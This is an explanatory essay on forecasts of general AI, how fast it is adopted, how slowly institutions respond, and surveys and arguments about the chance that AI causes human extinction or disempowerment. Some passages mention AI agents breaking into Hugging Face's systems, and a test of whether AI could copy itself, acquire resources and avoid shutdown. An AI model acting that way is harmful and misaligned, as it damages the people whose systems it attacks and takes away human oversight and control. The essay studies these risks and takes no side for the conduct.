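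Forecasts of general AI vary widely. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 if it arrived this century. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047.

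Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system brilliant at science but poor at teaching would not qualify. The institute also thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. These forecasts estimate when AI will reach a level of capability, not when people will lose control. That could happen earlier, through systems that are good enough in only a few important areas, or never.

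### How fast do people adopt it?

A machine that can do a job does not displace anyone until somebody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that they expect slow effects even if AI systems keep improving quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what to do with them, and then organisations and laws adapt. In a talk based on their essay, Narayanan compares the last stage to the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners rearranged whole factories around small motors on individual machines. Public power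 stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920.

Radiology is a more recent example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. Ethan Zuckerman reports in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn his prediction.

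People can also try AI without using it much. Narayanan cites figures showing that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which would follow if AI made those hours 25 per cent more productive.

More recent figures show faster adoption but limited effects. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, more than half would be using AI within five years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents,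 up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

This evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy so far, and is some reason to expect gradual disempowerment to take decades. Slow adoption offers much less protection against a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and the same applies to an AI system that breaks into computers by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, didn't need anyone to retrain staff or change the law.

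AI companies might also improve AI quickly by using it themselves. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a central point on which Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who expect very fast change. Slow adoption elsewhere will not hold developers back much if they can make most of the progress inside a laboratory, but it will if AI has to learn from years of real use, as self-driving cars did.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere near AI that could improve itself, though they admitted they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they need independent confirmation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues,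 2026), agents given two unpublished research questions did all the engineering, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results. Self-improvement is therefore closer than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, but AI still seems to need people's scientific judgement.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that some of the essay's other predictions are failing. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against a donor's interests, so this finding doesn't strictly refute the prediction, but it makes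 the prediction seem less likely to hold.

Even if the slow view is right, displacement may only come later. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that steady progress over several decades could still produce machines able to do much of what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know what happens after that.

### How fast do institutions respond?

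The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, in 1987. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and poorer ones followed by 2010, 36 years after the warning.

The last part of the negotiation was much faster. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the treaty only 28 months later. They had already agreed on a framework for cooperation that March, and chemists had spent a decade studying the problem. Governments took longer to agree on nuclear weapons, completing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 after seeing what an atomic bomb could do in 1945.

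If a response to AI took 13 years from spring 2026, it would produce a treaty in 2039. If METR's trend continues, AI will be able to do year-long software tasks about a decade earlier. A response as fast as the last stage of the ozone negotiations would take 28 months. AI would be able to do year-long tasks in about the same time if the length of the tasks it could do doubled every four months. Governments can move faster in an emergency, as when they closed schools and borders within weeks in 2020, but each country could do that alone, without having to trust its rivals.

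Preparation could therefore save years. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now, because there is a real possibility that AI will be as important as the industrial revolution within ten years. Governments could also slow AI down to give institutions more time. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* discusses Amodei's proposal to do this with a speed limit on using AI to develop better AI.

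### Thirty years or three?

If AI took 30 years to replace most human work, people would have time to correct mistakes. Governments could try a response that took 13 years, see it fail, and try another. Many workers would retire before a machine could do their jobs. Voters could watch what happened in countries that adopted AI sooner and choose differently. Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out this kind of reaction.

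But 30 years is also long enough for people to get used to losing control. Suppose 5 per cent of a tax office's staff leave each year, and their replacements never learn to do the work without AI. After 30 years, only about 21 per cent of the staff would know how to do it without AI (0.95^30). Voters born after the change began might think it normal for machines to make most decisions, and so might not try to correct the problem.

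If the same change took three years, about 86 per cent of the staff would still know how to do the work. People would remember how things used to be, and many would probably object. But a new treaty would probably not be ready in time, and countries that vote every four or five years might not hold an election during those years. People would therefore have little chance to correct the change or get used to it.

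Biological evolution could not turn humanity into a superorganism in time to affect any of this. In the experiment Rainey described, mixtures of bacteria went through 35 rounds of selection in 70 days, but 35 human generations would take almost 900 years. Even if general AI does not arrive until 2050, only about one human generation will pass before then. If people need much closer coordination to keep control, they will have to design it through laws, treaties and inspections.

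## How likely do researchers think it is, and why do they disagree?

Researchers who have estimated the chance that people would not survive advanced AI have given answers from 0 to 100 per cent. Most were answering questions that combined extinction with disempowerment, and few were looking beyond this century.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI venues since 2016. In its most quoted question, the group asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because the question combines two outcomes, someone who expects people to live on indefinitely, well cared for but powerless, could answer 90 per cent while putting the chance of extinction at zero.

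In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this question, giving a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. A few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. For example, if five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 70 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 17.6 per cent.

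AI Impacts collected the answers for its newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The doubling of the median is less dramatic than it looks, because people tend to give round numbers. If 49 researchers in 100 answer 10 per cent and the rest answer 5, the median is 5, but it doubles if two more switch to 10. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25.

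About 10 per cent of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited to its survey replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results are too high. For example, if those who replied gave an average of 18 per cent and everyone else would have given an average of 5 per cent, the average for all the invited researchers would be 6.3 per cent.

AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by hiding the topic in its invitations, paying participants and sending many reminders, according to its *FAQ*. These steps don't help with people who open the survey and dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The sample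 also probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less, and some of these researchers are among the most worried.

Small changes in wording affect the answers too. In 2023 AI Impacts gave different researchers different versions of the question, with these results from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

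| What researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

A disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than one caused by AI advances in general. But the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave higher probabilities, perhaps because it described how the disaster could happen.

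University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and found more optimism. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent expected more benefits than risks and 9 per cent expected more risks than benefits. When the team asked what worried researchers most, only 3 per cent named existential risk. The team's article, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "suggests not". That conclusion is too strong, because researchers who worry more about something else may still think existential risk is likely enough to guard against.

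### Newer polls

Surveys since 2025 have mostly measured something other than the likelihood of extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. But a catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths, about one person in 8,000 worldwide, or $100 billion in losses, an amount a single hurricane can cause.

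The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give an estimate.

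In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. The sample is small, and a "major risk" could mean something much milder than extinction.

### Superforecasters against experts

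In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers estimated risks and tried to persuade one another. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing this by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent, and the gap narrowed little during the tournament.

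Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within a year or so. The experts know more about AI, but some may have chosen the field because they were already afraid of it. Early results favour the experts slightly. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But across all the tournament's short-term questions, the institute found that people who feared extinction were neither more nor less accurate than the rest.

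*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. The worried participants gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. They read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about 5 per cent.

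### Ten per cent within a decade

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* notes that this was his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he called the risk from current models low. He fears superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

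International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate" for AI killing all humans within a decade. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* turns this into a stronger claim, that the chance is 10 per cent. The summary at the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also changes Hubinger's words. It places the danger "this decade", while the article below it correctly gives "within the next decade", a period that ends about six years later.

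Other warnings from the same weeks concern different outcomes. International Business Times lists Hinton's and Hubinger's figures alongside Dario Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent and calls them "different numbers on the same claim". But Amodei's range is for a civilisational catastrophe, which people might survive. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. Christiano was describing permanent disempowerment and did not give a probability.

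The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading labs. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found these people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview. The interviews therefore show that serious researchers hold such views, but not how common those views are.

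Yann LeCun dismisses these percentages as gut feelings, and Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

Some critics also suspect a commercial motive, since a company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power. Coxon denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt", and a resignation letter accusing two companies of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to have been written to promote either. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers that they should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. But money can also bias people towards reassurance, since employees who own shares lose money if governments halt AI development. Suspicion about motives is a good reason to check an argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

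Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and the median answer was the familiar 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters 18 per cent of the time. Kauk concludes that the models are probably echoing what people have written, so treating their agreement as extra evidence would mean counting the same human opinions twice.

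### Where the arguments part ways

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for where optimists and pessimists disagree. They used 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers have given long interviews since 2018. Language models summarised what each guest said about the dangers of AI, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises. The models labelled every premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement, and added premises the speaker had left unstated.

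The models then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. For each inconsistent pair, they searched for conflicting premises. They separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved another disagreement.

LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulation as spam filters block junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to stay free of faults for a century or more while it kept changing itself. Both think extinction would be terrible. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, whether friendly AI systems could make failures recoverable,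 and whether past countermeasures are any guide to a danger that allows no second try.

This pair is fairly typical. Across the debate on existential risk, claims about causes made up 40 per cent of root disagreements and forecasts 26 per cent. Claims about present facts made up 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of root disagreements. Value judgements made up 11 per cent of root disagreements. The speakers mostly accept the same facts and want humanity to survive, but disagree about what will happen and why. Rosenberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by bringing real opponents together, which makes the result more credible.

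The method has several weaknesses. One podcast host chose the guests, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so a few talkative guests can have a large influence. Many of the value judgements are the models' guesses, because speakers left more than 40 per cent of them unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the AI-written summaries, not the interviews, and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the later step, in which the models labelled what each pair disagreed about. Koçak and colleagues did not try to judge which side was right.

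### Four disputes that multiply

The disagreements over extinction can be sorted into four questions.

Ten of the podcast's guests argued that there is no credible near-term route to superintelligence, and 52 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. These views are a good reason to doubt Hubinger's ten-year figure. They are a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction in the long run, because a breakthrough could still come in, say, 2080.

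**Motive.** The pessimists' most common argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Some optimists replied that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI can do damage without such drives, but it doesn't suggest that AI would set out to harm people.

Researchers also disagree about how well people would respond to the danger. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, but he could only cite cases that people survived. Yampolskiy's standard of perfect, permanent safety may also be too strict, because a fault need not be fatal if people can detect and repair it.

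The question of whether a catastrophe would kill everyone gets the least attention, partly because the usual survey wording lets people skip it. RAND's researchers and Ryan Greenblatt argue that even a catastrophe that killed most people might leave some alive. Someone who agreed with Hubinger about everything else could therefore still give a much lower figure than his.

Small differences on each question add up to a large difference in the answer. Suppose a sceptic gives a 25 per cent chance that AI becomes capable enough, and the same chance to each later step if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is then

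0.25^4 ≈ 0.0039

or about 0.4 per cent. Someone who gives each step 42 per cent gets about 3.1 per cent. These are close to the superforecasters' and experts' medians in the 2022 tournament. An eightfold gap can therefore come from two people who both think every step is more likely to fail than to succeed.

### What can such a number mean?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance of extinction by AI, because these are based on neither a record of past cases nor a reliable calculation. Insurers, by contrast, can count past house fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

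The usual reply is that the number measures how strongly somebody believes something. A person who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance is as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Such a number can still help people spot inconsistencies and see whether they really disagree, but it also leaves out a lot. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts about AI to each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest to disagreement between experts.

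People usually decide whose forecasts to trust by checking how earlier ones turned out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AI experts have no track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Nobody can ever build a track record of predicting human extinction, because the forecasts can be checked only if humanity survives, and then whoever gave the lowest probability will look most accurate.

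Even ten years of survival would teach us very little. Suppose you think it equally likely that the true risk for the decade is 10 per cent or 1 per cent. If humanity survives, the probability that the higher figure was right falls only from 50 per cent to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48 per cent

The evidence isn't precise enough to choose between 5 and 10 per cent, and a policy that depended on the difference would be a bad one. But the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent reflects two very different views of how AI will develop, and research on deception, control and self-improvement can test parts of each.

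### A decade is not the long run

Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, Svenska Dagbladet's poll runs to 2050, and the tournament runs to 2100. A researcher could give a low probability of extinction for any of these periods and still think it nearly certain by the year 3000.

The main AI Impacts question has no time limit, but the researchers may have answered it with one in mind. In 2023 their mean estimate was 16.2 per cent without a limit and 14.4 per cent for the next 100 years. Taken literally, all later centuries together add less than two percentage points. If the danger stayed at 14.4 per cent a century, the chance of disaster within 1,000 years would be about 79 per cent. Either these researchers expect the danger to fall steeply after the next 100 years, or most of them were not thinking that far ahead.

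Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to cause very bad outcomes within the next 1,000 years, including a severe fall in human wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics gave about 30 per cent and the worried participants about 40 per cent. Some of this convergence must come from the broader question, which includes outcomes that humanity would survive. But the sceptics who thought an existential catastrophe by 2100 almost impossible were still far from confident that AI would turn out well in the long run.
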